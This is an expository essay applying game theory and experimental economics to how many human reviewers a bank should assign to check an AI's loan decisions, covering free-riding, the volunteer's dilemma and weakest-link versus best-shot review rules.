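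A reviewer's catch saves them the penalty B only if the AI has erred, which happens with probability p, and every colleague has missed the error, which happens with probability m^(n−1). The reviewer keeps lowering their own miss probability until the next small reduction costs as much as it saves. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone ends up at the same m, where

−c′(m) = p × B × m^(n−1).

The left side is the marginal cost of care. It has a minus sign because the cost c(m) falls as the miss probability rises.

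If another reviewer joined and nobody changed their effort, the right side would shrink, because the newcomer might catch the error instead. The last bit of care would no longer be worth the effort, so everyone would take less care until the two sides were equal again at a higher m. Cheng's lemma is that each reviewer's miss probability always rises with n.

To find out what happens to the group, multiply both sides by m and divide by pB:

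m^n = −m × c′(m)/(pB).

The left side is the probability that an error goes undetected. The number of reviewers doesn't appear on the right, so it affects that probability only through m. When m rises, the first factor on the right rises too, but marginal cost falls, because a careless reviewer can improve with less extra effort than a careful one. If a 1% rise in m cuts marginal cost by more than 1%, the product falls and the group lets fewer errors through.

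Economists call that percentage response an elasticity. Cheng's proposition is that undetected errors fall as n rises only if the elasticity of marginal monitoring cost with respect to the miss probability, ignoring its minus sign, is greater than 1. If the elasticity is high, easing off slightly lowers the marginal cost a lot, so reviewers don't ease off very far. If it is low, they have to become much more careless before the work is worth its cost again, and the group catches fewer errors than before.

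### The same condition in terms of effort

The condition is easier to picture if effort is a quantity x, with a miss probability of e^(−x), as in the example of the split penalty. In these terms, Cheng's equation becomes

undetected-error probability = cost of the last unit of effort ÷ (pB).

Adding a reviewer leads everyone to choose a lower x. If the cost of effort is convex, meaning that each unit is harder than the one before, each reviewer's last unit is now easier and fewer errors get through. If every unit is equally hard, the number of errors that get through doesn't change. If the cost is concave, meaning that each unit is easier than the one before, reviewers stop while effort is still hard, and more errors get through.

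Cheng's paper has no numerical example, but an invented family of cost curves shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that marginal cost is k × m^(−ε), where k is the cost per unit of the very first effort and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity in Cheng's condition. Putting this into the equilibrium equation gives

m = r^(1/(n−1+ε)), and so m^n = r^(n/(n−1+ε)),

where r = k/(pB) is the cost-to-stake ratio. With a $100 stake and k of $10, r is 0.1 and the shares of errors that get through are:

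| Cost of effort | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave (ε = 0.5) | 1% | 4.6% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Linear (ε = 1) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Convex (ε = 2) | 31.6% | 21.5% | 17.8% | 12.3% |

With a concave cost of effort, adding a second reviewer more than quadruples the number of undetected errors. A lone reviewer does the harder early work and continues into the easier later work, missing only 1% of errors. Each of two reviewers misses 21.5%, because neither has enough reason to go that far. With a convex cost, the pair does better because neither has to do the later work, which is now the harder part.

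All three rows approach 10% as the team grows. In a very large team each reviewer does almost nothing, so only the cost of the first bit of effort matters, which is the same in every row.

The readers in the first loan example also belong to this family, with ε = 3 and k = 80 cents, which is why adding a second reader reduced undetected errors.

The family differs from Cheng's model in one respect. Cheng assumes that a perfect check is infinitely costly, but in this family it costs $20 when ε is 0.5 and k is $10. The harm doesn't depend on this difference. If x units of effort cost k × ln(1 + x), a perfect check is infinitely costly, but each additional unit of effort still costs less than the one before. Under this cost function, with r at 0.1, a second reviewer raises undetected errors from 2.0% to 3.8%.

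Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found a similar condition for groups that compete for a prize, such as lobbies. A larger group is more likely to win, even if its members must divide the prize, when the cost of effort grows at least as fast as the square of effort. Reviewers at the loan desk who split one penalty also have less at stake each. If their cost grows with the square of effort, adding a reviewer leaves total scrutiny unchanged, and scrutiny increases only if the cost grows faster than that.

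### One reviewer who does all the work

The 4.6% in the table is for the case where both reviewers behave alike. Cheng considers only this symmetric equilibrium, but when ε is below 1, another exists in which one reviewer does everything and the other does nothing.

Suppose the active reviewer works as hard as someone working alone and misses 1% of errors. The idle colleague's expected penalty is then 1% of $100, or $1. Reducing their own miss probability by the first percentage point would cost the colleague about 10 cents and save 1 cent in expected penalty. So the colleague stays idle, the active reviewer has good reason to keep working as hard, and the bank again misses 1% of errors.

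The bank can do this by naming one person as responsible for each file. It doesn't have to watch that person, because the full penalty gives them enough reason to work. The two reviewers also gain if they take turns. The active reviewer bears $18 in effort and $1 in expected penalty, and the idle one bears $1, so each averages $10 per application, compared with about $15 when both check every file halfheartedly.

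Reviewers might arrive at this arrangement by themselves. If the first happens to miss 20% of errors instead of 21.5%, the second does best by easing off and missing 25%. The first then does best by missing only 16%, the second responds by missing 39%, and soon only the first is working. This requires each reviewer to learn how hard the other is looking, perhaps from how often the other raises an objection. If they can't tell, both could go on making a halfhearted effort.

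Naming one person is a bad idea if the cost is convex. With an ε of 2, the named reviewer would miss 31.6% of errors, compared with 21.5% when two people both check. The colleague would have good reason to check too, and the bank should let them. Even if the cost is concave, naming one person means giving up the second verdict, which was part of Landau's case for duplication.

### Files that are slow to start and work that is tiring

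A review takes a lot of effort to start when the reviewer must understand a lot before they can find anything. To judge a self-employed applicant, for example, a reviewer may have to read three years of accounts and work out which debts belong to the business. After that, checking one more figure against the accounts takes seconds. Because most of the work comes early, the cost of effort is concave, at least at first. Two reviewers both have to read the accounts, and each may doubt that it's worth doing when a colleague is reading them too.

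Checking gets harder the more of it one person does when the work is tiring or the easy errors run out. Someone who compares hundreds of payslips with the figures in the AI's summary can start at once, but their attention fades, and the mistakes left after a first pass are usually the hard ones to spot. Esteban and Ray give a more general reason, which is that the more time a person gives to a task, the more valuable their remaining time becomes. For work like this, adding a new reviewer is better than having the same person check for another hour.

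Many reviews have both features. In the original loan example, a lone reviewer reads for twelve minutes. If each reviewer must first spend ten minutes on the accounts, at 80 cents a minute, that adds $8 for each reviewer before they can catch anything. One reviewer still misses 20% of errors, and two miss only 9%, because both still find the review worth starting.

With three reviewers, it is no longer worthwhile for all of them to open every file. If they haven't agreed who will skip which files, each opens about 93% of them and the group misses 7% of errors. With four reviewers, each opens about 71%, and the share of errors missed goes back up to 9%. With ten, each opens only 28%, and the group misses 14%. In this example, a team of three misses the fewest errors, though even ten reviewers miss fewer than one does. When the whole cost lies in starting (ε = 0), the problem becomes the volunteer's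 dilemma.

Pecorino and Temimi's *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (2008) adds a small cost of taking part to a version of Esteban and Ray's model in which larger groups otherwise provide more of a shared good. Even with this small cost, large groups provide none of the good if members' shares of the benefit shrink enough as the group grows. This is a greater concern for a bank that splits its penalty among many reviewers than for one that charges each reviewer the full penalty.

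A bank could measure the shape of its own cost curve by giving reviewers old files with known errors and recording how many they find after five, ten and twenty minutes. Bunn suggested a similar test for nuclear sites, where mock attackers already test the guards, but warned that people who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk. This matters less for the bank, which would be measuring how quickly willing reviewers find errors. It would still have to ask them how tiring the later minutes were, because time alone doesn't show how burdensome the work was.

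## The volunteer's dilemma: the chance that nobody checks

When most of the work of a review is getting started, a reviewer's main decision is whether to open the file. If everyone leaves it to a colleague, the AI's decision goes through with no human check. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of problem as a game in which one volunteer is enough, each member would rather someone else volunteered, and everyone loses if nobody does. He meant the game to capture the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968 among bystanders at an emergency.

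### Why the chance rises with the size of the group

Suppose checking a loan application costs a reviewer c = $10 of effort and catches any error. If nobody checks, each reviewer again loses b = $100 on average. The cost-to-stake ratio, c/b, is therefore 0.1, and a lone reviewer always checks.

Now suppose n identical reviewers decide whether to check at the same time, without talking. They can't all be certain to check, because each could then save $10 by abstaining, and they can't all be certain to abstain, because each would then rather spend $10 than lose $100. So if they behave alike, each abstains with some probability q between 0 and 1.

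Checking costs a reviewer c. Abstaining costs b if all n − 1 colleagues also abstain, which happens with probability q^(n−1). A reviewer will leave the choice to chance only if both options cost the same on average:

c = b × q^(n−1), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that all n reviewers abstain is therefore

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Reviewers | Chance that each abstains | Average number who check | Chance that nobody checks |
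|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 56% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 2.3 | 7.7% |

In equilibrium, the chance that all of a reviewer's colleagues abstain must be exactly 10%, however many colleagues there are. If it were higher, the reviewer would always check, and if it were lower, the reviewer would never check. The file goes unchecked when the reviewer abstains too, so the chance that nobody checks is 10% multiplied by the reviewer's own chance of abstaining. That chance climbs towards 100% as the group grows, which is why the last column rises towards 10%. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, give the general limit as c/b.

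Total effort also rises, from one check per file to an average of 2.3. The extra checks don't prevent the failures because the checks are spread across files at random, so some files get four and others none.

The reviewers gain nothing from having colleagues. Checking and abstaining cost the same on average, so each reviewer still bears $10 per file, and ten reviewers together bear $100 for a job that one could do for $10. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, note that some theorists doubt whether rational people would play this equilibrium. A player could guarantee the same payoff by always volunteering, as the game theorist John Harsanyi's theory recommends. But if everyone did this, each would again have a reason to abstain.

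Reviewers' decisions to check can look random even if nobody decides at random. A review may be more of a burden on some days than on others, and reviewers may know only their own burden. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020), in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, extend a model of this kind, in which people volunteer when their burden is low enough compared with the benefit. The threshold falls as the group grows, so each person is less likely to volunteer.

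The assumption that a check catches everything matters more. If a check catches only 80% of errors, a lone reviewer misses 20%. Two reviewers would both check every file, because the second check costs $10 and saves $16, and together they would miss 4%. The dilemma begins with a third reviewer, when the share of errors missed rises to 4.4%. With ten reviewers, it reaches 9.9%.

### When one person is expected to check

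As with a concave cost of effort, the game also has equilibria in which one reviewer does all the checking and the rest do none. There are n such equilibria, one for each reviewer, and in each, every file gets exactly one check.

Identical strangers have trouble reaching any of these equilibria. Each would prefer that someone else check, and nothing singles anyone out to do it. Any reason one reviewer has for not checking applies equally to the others. Goeree and Holt therefore consider these equilibria less plausible unless the players have some way to coordinate.

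At a bank, the coordination could be as simple as a rota or a rule that assigns files by their last digit, as long as everyone knows it. Naming a responsible person also amounts to giving identical people different contracts. Even a partial assignment helps. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that in some equilibria, certain members never volunteer and the others randomise. If seven of ten reviewers are off duty and everyone knows which seven, the other three behave like a group of three, and the chance that nobody checks falls from 7.7% to 3.2%.

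### What happens in the laboratory

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that individuals volunteer less in larger groups and that larger groups fail more often. Experiments support the first prediction more reliably than the second. The early bystander studies could test only the first. Kopányi-Peuker explains that each group in Darley and Latané's experiment had one real participant and the rest were the experimenters' assistants. The experiment could therefore show that a person was less likely to report an emergency when others were present, but not how often a group of real bystanders would have failed to report it.

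Goeree and Holt discuss a 1995 questionnaire experiment by Axel Franzen, with groups of 2 to 101 people and a cost of volunteering equal to half the benefit. In pairs, 65% volunteered, compared with 20% to 35% in groups of seven or more. In theory, the chance that nobody volunteers should rise from 25% in pairs to almost 50% in the largest group. Franzen's volunteer rates imply that it instead fell from 12% to practically zero.

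Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found the same pattern in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Participants volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the prediction. In each of 20 rounds, every member received $1 if anyone volunteered and 20 cents if nobody did. Volunteering cost 20 cents, so c/b was 0.25.

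Their explanation is that people choose noisily. In a Nash equilibrium, people always take the option that pays more, even if the difference is a fraction of a cent. In a "quantal response equilibrium", they usually take the better option, but make mistakes more often as the difference shrinks. Each person also takes into account how often the others make mistakes. The noise may be miscalculation, or it may reflect motives that the payoffs leave out, such as a sense of duty.

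Bland's *Application* re-analyzes the data and estimates how noisy the choices were. The estimate implies that people would pick an option worth 10 cents more than the alternative about 75% of the time. The last column below is the product of the fitted chances of abstaining.

| Group size | Volunteer rate, Nash | Volunteer rate, noisy choice | Nobody volunteers, Nash | Nobody volunteers, noisy choice |
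|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Noise pulls everyone's volunteer rate towards 50%, which makes pairs less reliable than the Nash prediction and large groups more reliable. In a group of twelve, the rate rises only from 12% to 20%, but the change applies to all twelve people, so the chance that they all abstain falls from 22% to 7%. Goeree and Holt prove that with any noise at all, this chance eventually goes to zero as the group grows.

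This is less reassuring for a bank choosing between one reviewer and several. The experiment had no groups of one, but with the same amount of noise, a lone person would fail to volunteer only about once in 800 rounds, because not volunteering would forfeit 60 cents. Every group in the table failed far more often. Noise can explain why groups of twelve fail less often than groups of three, but twelve people are still less dependable than one person who knows that nobody else will act.

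Some participants also volunteered much more than others, and the differences were larger than noise alone would produce. A large group's reliability may therefore come partly from the chance that it includes someone who nearly always volunteers.

Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. In the experiment, 648 participants at universities in Amsterdam and Valencia each made a single choice. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one person volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8.

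| Group size | Volunteered at a cost of €5 | Volunteered at a cost of €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% |
| 15 | 20% | 11% |
| 39 | 23% | 23% |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% |

People were less likely to volunteer in groups of 15 than in groups of 3, though the evidence for this was weak. In larger groups, the rate levelled off or rose. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer when volunteering cost €5, and 59% had none when it cost €8. Every group larger than three had at least one volunteer, although theory predicts that groups of about 100 would have none half the time at the lower cost and 80% of the time at the higher one.

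However, there were only six groups of 15 people at each cost and one group of each larger size. At an individual rate of 11%, a group of 15 would have no volunteer about 17% of the time, so six successes in a row prove little. The individual rates are better evidence. If around a fifth of people volunteer, a hundred strangers are almost certain to include a volunteer.

The large groups achieved this reliability by duplicating effort. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 when one payment would have been enough. Even so, the group earned 90% of what it would have earned with exactly one volunteer, because the benefit to 103 people was so large. For a bank, having 22 people read the same loan file would be a more serious waste.

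### Online workers who ignored the size of the team

In laboratory experiments, volunteering usually means giving up some money. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) asked volunteers to do real work instead. They hired people through a German online job platform to rate 30 comments from a web forum, partly by judging whether each contained hate speech. The job took an average of 14.5 minutes and paid €0.90. The workers then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anyone volunteered, every member would receive another €0.90.

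Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, and between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered at each size. Team size made no difference, although 93% of workers correctly remembered it. Other workers faced the same choice alone. Only 27% of them agreed to continue when there was no extra pay, so the work was a burden. The share rose to 68% when they would be paid only for doing the work themselves, which is higher than in teams of any size, so having teammates reduced volunteering.

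The result has held up well. The 2020 version of the study covered almost 2,800 workers in eight conditions, with teams of up to 400. Some workers did not know their exact team size, which in theory should encourage volunteering, but this had no effect either. A replication with 2,733 people on the same platform again found volunteer rates of 52% to 55%.

Here a team was more reliable than a person working alone. About 32% of the lone workers turned down the paid work. In teams of three, 49% declined, which implies that all three would decline about 12% of the time. In teams of 30, everyone would almost never decline together. This differs from the theoretical result because the theory assumes that a lone person always acts. Many of the workers who declined probably decided that €0.90 wasn't worth another quarter of an hour, so the volunteer's dilemma doesn't describe their choice. The same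 applies to a bank whose reviewers care too little about the penalty to check even when they are alone.

The more likely workers thought it was that someone else would volunteer, the more likely they were to volunteer themselves. A worker who cared only about money would do the opposite. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people who expect their colleagues to help don't want to seem lazy by comparison. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so workers who were inclined to volunteer may have assumed that others were too.

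The purpose of the work may also affect how much volunteering falls as teams grow. In a further experiment with 338 people, some learned that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among them, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of three to 55% in teams of 30. When the ratings had a scientific use, it fell from 73% to 64%, which was not statistically significant. The experiment had too few people in each condition to establish that the two declines differ. Even if each person volunteers only 55% of the time, a team of 30 will practically always have at least one volunteer.

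That reasoning assumes that people abstain independently, which is reasonable for strangers on the internet but less so for colleagues. If all of a bank's reviewers skip optional checks on the busiest tenth of days, nobody will do those checks on those days, even if the bank has 30 reviewers. The online workers also made this choice only once, whereas loan reviewers make it many times a week and may gradually learn that somebody else usually opens the file.

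### Sharing the work

In the basic game, if two people volunteer, each does the whole job. Weesie and Franzen analysed a version in which the volunteers divide the work equally. At the loan desk, two reviewers who volunteered might each read half the file.

The average burden of volunteering falls, so people volunteer more often. With c/b at 0.1, the chance that nobody checks falls from 1% to 0.3% for two reviewers, and from 7.7% to 2.1% for ten. This chance still rises with group size, but it approaches 2.7% instead of 10%.

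Weesie and Franzen tested this with a questionnaire that 465 students in Bern completed correctly. The students were in groups of two, four or eight, and volunteering cost either 40 or 80 points for a benefit of 100. In pairs with the high cost, sharing the cost raised the volunteer rate from 21% to 53%, which cuts the implied chance of no volunteer from 62% to 22%. Sharing reduced that chance in five of the six comparisons. In groups of eight with the low cost, the chance rose from 11% to 14%.

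Group size again did not have the effect the theory predicted. Without sharing, and at the low cost, the chance of no volunteer should have risen from 16% in pairs to 36% in groups of eight, but the students' choices imply that it fell from 29% to 11%.

Sharing the work thus makes it more likely that somebody opens the file. But if a bank splits a file between two reviewers, only one person reads each page, so nobody else can catch what that person misses. Each reviewer could also skim their own half, which brings back the moral hazard that the all-or-nothing game leaves out.

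### When one reviewer finds the check easier

Differences between people can help a group decide who should act, but in the randomising equilibrium the wrong people can end up acting. *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009) gives the example of three bystanders who see someone drowning. Only one can swim, yet in this equilibrium the non-swimmers are expected to jump in.

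Each reviewer will randomise between checking and abstaining only if the others' behaviour makes the two options equally good. Suppose a check costs an experienced reviewer $10 and a trainee $50, and each would lose $100 if nobody checked. The trainee will randomise only if the experienced reviewer abstains half the time, since half of $100 is $50. The experienced reviewer will randomise only if the trainee abstains 10% of the time. So the trainee checks 90% of the time and the experienced reviewer 50%, even though a check costs the trainee more.

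People behave more sensibly than the randomising equilibrium predicts. Healy and Pate had 144 students play 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with the same payoffs as Goeree and colleagues used, except that volunteering cost some people 20 cents and others 60 cents. In the randomising equilibrium for pairs whose members knew their costs differed, the low-cost member volunteers 25% of the time and the high-cost member 75%. The low-cost members actually volunteered 92% of the time and the high-cost members 16%.

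These rates imply that nobody volunteered in about 7% of the unequal pairs. When both members had the low cost, each volunteered only 51% of the time, which implies that nobody volunteered in about 24% of pairs. Raising one member's cost therefore made the pair more reliable, because it made clear who should act. The effect was weaker in groups of six, where the low-cost members volunteered 53% of the time, probably because each could expect another low-cost member to volunteer.

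Other work gives mixed support. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, found that unequal groups were better at getting someone to punish a norm violator. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, found that players did not always settle on the equilibrium in which the low-cost person volunteers, even when it was safer for players unsure what the others would do. A model of noisy choice fitted their data best.

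A bank could use this by telling its reviewers about each other's specialities. If they all know that one reviewer handles self-employed applicants much faster than the rest, that person is the obvious one to open those files. Two such specialists would face the original dilemma again, because each could leave the files to the other.

### Waiting to see whether someone else acts

Reviewers can usually decide at different times whether to check a file. For example, they may share a queue in which anyone can claim a file and the others can see that it has been claimed. This prevents duplicated work, but it also gives each reviewer a reason to wait for someone else to claim the file.

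Kopányi-Peuker describes two experiments of this kind. In Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), members of nine-person groups volunteered sooner than theory predicts. In Babcock and colleagues (2017), groups of three had two minutes in which any member could make an investment that benefited all of them, and the round ended once someone did. About 84% of groups succeeded, more than the randomising equilibrium predicts. In roughly two-thirds of those cases, the investment came at the last moment.

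The remaining 16% failed even though they could see that nobody had acted. A deadline partly explains this, because in the final second the members again have to choose at the same time, without knowing whether someone else is about to click. Neither experiment is described alongside an otherwise identical one without waiting, so it is unclear how much waiting lowers the chance of failure. A bank could avoid the last-second problem by assigning any unclaimed file to a particular reviewer well before the loan is due to go through. The other reviewers might then wait for the assignment, but somebody would still check the file.

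## Total effort, weakest link and best shot: how the review rule changes the incentive

The volunteer's dilemma and Cheng's model differ in how the group's result depends on its members' efforts. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that this affects how much people free-ride. He compared three rules. The result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts under total effort, the smallest effort under weakest link, and the largest effort under best shot.

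In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) applies these rules to the programmers and administrators who keep computer systems running, and illustrates them with the defence of a city. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders or on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

### Which rule fits which review

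Two reviewers who search the same file independently are close to the total-effort case. Their efforts add up, as in the split-penalty example, as long as they don't look in the same places in the same order.

If two reviewers work down the same checklist from the top, the rule is closer to best shot. A reviewer who reaches item 40 has found everything that a colleague who stopped at item 15 found, so the colleague's work adds nothing. Similarly, if all the members of a panel read a report in the same way, only the most thorough reading counts.

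When reviewers each check a different part of the file, such as the applicant's income and the valuation of the house, the weakest-link model fits well only if errors are concentrated where the checking is weakest. This can happen with fraud, because a fraudster who knows that nobody looks hard at valuations will forge the valuation. But the AI's unintentional mistakes don't depend on which reviewer is less careful, so good work on one part is still useful when a colleague neglects the other.

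### Two reviewers with unequal costs

In Varian's model, reviewer i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. The expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ,

where F is the sum, minimum or maximum of the two efforts. P is the probability of success, which rises with F but by less and less. At the loan desk, vᵢ is the $100 that a reviewer expects to lose on an application if nobody checks it, and P is the chance of catching an error, 1 − e^(−F).

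A lone reviewer does best to stop at x̄ᵢ = ln(vᵢ/cᵢ). The benefit-cost ratio vᵢ/cᵢ equals 1/r, where r is the cost-to-stake ratio. Suppose a unit of effort costs an experienced reviewer $10 and a trainee $25 under every review rule. Working alone, the experienced reviewer would do 2.3 units and miss 10% of errors, and the trainee would do 1.4 units and miss 25%.

Under total effort, each reviewer tops up the other's work to the level they would choose alone:

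x₁ = x̄₁ − x₂, or nothing if the colleague has already done that much.

If the trainee did one unit, the experienced reviewer would add 1.3, bringing the total to 2.3. That is well above the 1.4 the trainee wants, so the trainee would cut back and the experienced reviewer would make up the difference. In the only equilibrium, the experienced reviewer does all 2.3 units. In general, the person with the highest benefit-cost ratio does everything and the others free-ride.

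That person may not be the cheapest checker. If the trainee stood to lose $500 per application because a miss would get them fired, their ratio would be 20, compared with 10 for the experienced reviewer. The trainee would then do all the work, at two and a half times the experienced reviewer's cost per unit.

Under weakest link, doing more than the colleague achieves nothing, so each reviewer matches the other up to their own limit:

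x₁ = the smaller of x₂ and x̄₁.

Any effort level from 0 to 1.4 units is an equilibrium if both reviewers choose it. The best of these for both is 1.4, the most that the trainee is willing to do. The experienced reviewer would do more if the trainee did too, but the less motivated reviewer limits how much both do. They could also both do nothing, because neither can achieve anything alone.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the more motivated person doing all the work. But Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that if people are similar enough, best shot has several equilibria, each with a different person doing the work.

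The loan reviewers are similar enough for this to happen. If the trainee does 1.4 units, the experienced reviewer can do nothing and expect to lose $25. To outdo the trainee, the experienced reviewer would have to start from scratch, with $23 of effort and a remaining expected penalty of $10, for a total of $33, so they do nothing. Under total effort, they could have built on the trainee's work, spending about $9 to cut the expected penalty by $15.

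| Rule and equilibrium | Experienced reviewer's effort | Trainee's effort | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.3 | 0 | 10% |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.4 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Weakest link, worst equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Best shot, experienced reviewer works | 2.3 | 0 | 10% |
| Best shot, trainee works | 0 | 1.4 | 25% |

The result that one person does everything under total effort is unrealistic. It depends on each unit of effort costing the same as the one before. With a convex cost, the trainee might do some of the work.

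### Adding more people

Varian finds that identical reviewers supply the same total effort under the total-effort rule however many there are, as in Cheng's model when every unit of effort was equally hard. Under the weakest-link rule, the number of identical reviewers doesn't matter either, provided they settle on the best equilibrium.

When people differ in motivation, a larger group is more likely to include someone very motivated and someone very unmotivated. Suppose a new reviewer's cost is equally likely to be $10 or $25 a unit, and the bank can't tell which in advance. One reviewer misses 17.5% of errors on average. Under total effort, two reviewers miss about 14% and five miss about 10%, because a single low-cost reviewer is enough. Under weakest link, two miss about 21% and five miss about 25%, because a single high-cost reviewer limits the whole group.

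### Reviews that mix the rules

Splitting a file between two reviewers doesn't produce a weakest-link problem if the AI's errors are equally likely to be in either half. Each reviewer has half as much at stake but also half as much to read, so each is as careful with their half as they would be alone with a whole file. Neither has any reason to free-ride on the other or to match the other's effort. The experienced reviewer misses 10% of the errors in one half and the trainee misses 25% in the other, so together they miss 17.5%. The bank would do better to let the experienced reviewer read everything.

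Fraud and honest mistakes can also occur in the same files. The least careful reviewer then matters most, but the others still matter. Cornes and Hartley call such cases "weaker link". In their model, these rules have a single equilibrium, so people can't get stuck at one of many possible levels. But as the rule approaches weakest link, this equilibrium stays below the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule, and it gets worse as the group grows.

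When n reviewers are equally careful, extra care by one of them produces only about 1/n of the improvement they would get if everyone took extra care. So for identical reviewers with r = 0.1, 20% of errors get through with two reviewers and 30% with three. Splitting the penalty among reviewers gives the same figures, for much the same reason.

### Who should pay for a missed error

Under total effort, the experienced reviewer stops at a miss rate of 10% because they ignore the $100 per application that the trainee could also lose. Varian proposes fining the person with the lowest cost of effort an amount equal to everyone else's losses. The experienced reviewer would then lose $10,000 for a missed error, or an average of $200 per application if nobody checked. They would therefore cut the miss rate to 5%.

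Fining the trainee instead would change nothing. With $200 at stake, the trainee would want a miss rate of 12.5%, and the experienced reviewer's work already keeps the rate below that.

The extra fine makes sense if both people suffer from a failure, as two administrators who rely on the same server would, but not if both penalties represent the bank's single $5,000 loss.

The experienced reviewer could pay the fine to the trainee as compensation. The trainee would then lose nothing from an error and would do no work, which is harmless because the trainee wasn't going to work anyway. But Varian warns that if the compensation is too generous, the recipient may want the system to fail, which is also the problem with a budget breaker.

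Under weakest link, full compensation would be a mistake, since the bank needs both reviewers to work. Varian recommends a standard of due care, as in the law of negligence. Reviewers have to cover a colleague's loss only if they fall short of that standard.

In the example, the efficient standard is about 1.7 units each, which lets 17.5% of errors through. A trainee who did less would have $200 at stake, enough to justify 2.1 units of effort, so each trainee will meet the standard but not exceed it if they expect the other to do the same. Varian acknowledges that other equilibria remain, but argues that the standard gives people an obvious one to settle on.

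A standard of care is harder to enforce than a fine on the reviewer who can check most easily, because the bank can't observe how carefully each person worked. To impose the fine, it only has to know who that reviewer is. The bank could partly get around this problem by requiring steps that leave a record, such as phoning the applicant's employer, although reviewers might then do those steps and little else.

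### When the second reviewer can see the first one's effort

Varian shows that under total effort, reviewing in sequence never makes the system more reliable than reviewing at the same time, and may make it less reliable. The first reviewer can do less, expecting the second to make up for it.

If the trainee goes first, they do nothing, the experienced reviewer does 2.3 units, and the miss rate is 10% as before. If the experienced reviewer goes first, they can do the whole job and bear $33 in effort and expected penalty, or do nothing, knowing the trainee will then do 1.4 units, and bear only the $25 expected penalty. They do nothing, and the miss rate rises to 25%. If the trainee's cost were above $33 a unit, the trainee would do so little that the experienced reviewer would rather do the job. It is therefore safer for the less motivated person to go first.

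This result requires the second reviewer to see how much effort the first made. If the second sees only the word "confirmed" on the file, the first can't get the second to do more by slacking, and the two are in the same position as if they had worked at the same time. The first reviewer must also be unable to come back and finish the job later, or the second could wait for them to do so.

Under the weakest-link rule, it helps if the second reviewer can see the first's effort. The first reviewer knows that the second will match that effort, up to the second's own limit, so the first puts in 1.4 units and the two avoid the worse equilibria.

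*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested the prediction for total effort on 192 people at the University of Nottingham. In each of 15 rounds, each person was in a new pair and received 17 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared account. The account was worth more to one member of the pair than to the other.

| Who contributes first | Predicted total | Average total |
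|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 15 | 14.3 |
| Person who values the account less | 15 | 13.3 |
| Person who values the account more | 6 | 10.2 |

The order in which people contributed had the predicted effect, but it was only about half as large as the theory implies. Under the theory, one person should also contribute everything, which rarely happened. Many people who went second responded to a free-rider by contributing less than would have been best for themselves. That makes free-riding less attractive to the person who goes first, but when someone tries it anyway, the pair ends up with less in the account. At a bank, a second reviewer who resented a colleague's laziness might likewise pass a file after only half-checking it.

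When Gächter and colleagues widened the gap between the two members, the theory predicted that pairs would contribute 15 tokens in any order. Pairs contributed 14.3 on average across the three orders, so the order seems to matter mainly when either person might plausibly do the work.

The effect of order also depends on how people benefit from effort. A bank that gave a prize to whichever reviewer found the most errors would be running a contest. Hinnosaar (2024) proves in *Optimal sequential contests* that, for a broad class of contests, total effort rises when later players see earlier efforts. However, in the laboratory experiment reported in *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), total investment fell as players received more information about earlier moves. Neither the theory for total effort nor the contest evidence gives the bank much reason to expect reviewers to work harder if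 they see each other's effort.

### Best shot and weakest link in the laboratory

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules on pairs of players. Theory predicts that free-riding is least common under weakest link and most common under best shot. When one player moved after the other, the results strongly supported the theory for all three rules. When both players chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the predicted outcomes.

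Weakest link works much less well in larger groups. In an experiment published in 1990 by John Van Huyck and two colleagues, pairs often coordinated on the best equilibrium, but groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell towards the worst one. This is a serious problem for Hirshleifer's suggestion that people will settle on the equilibrium best for everyone, and Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported it.

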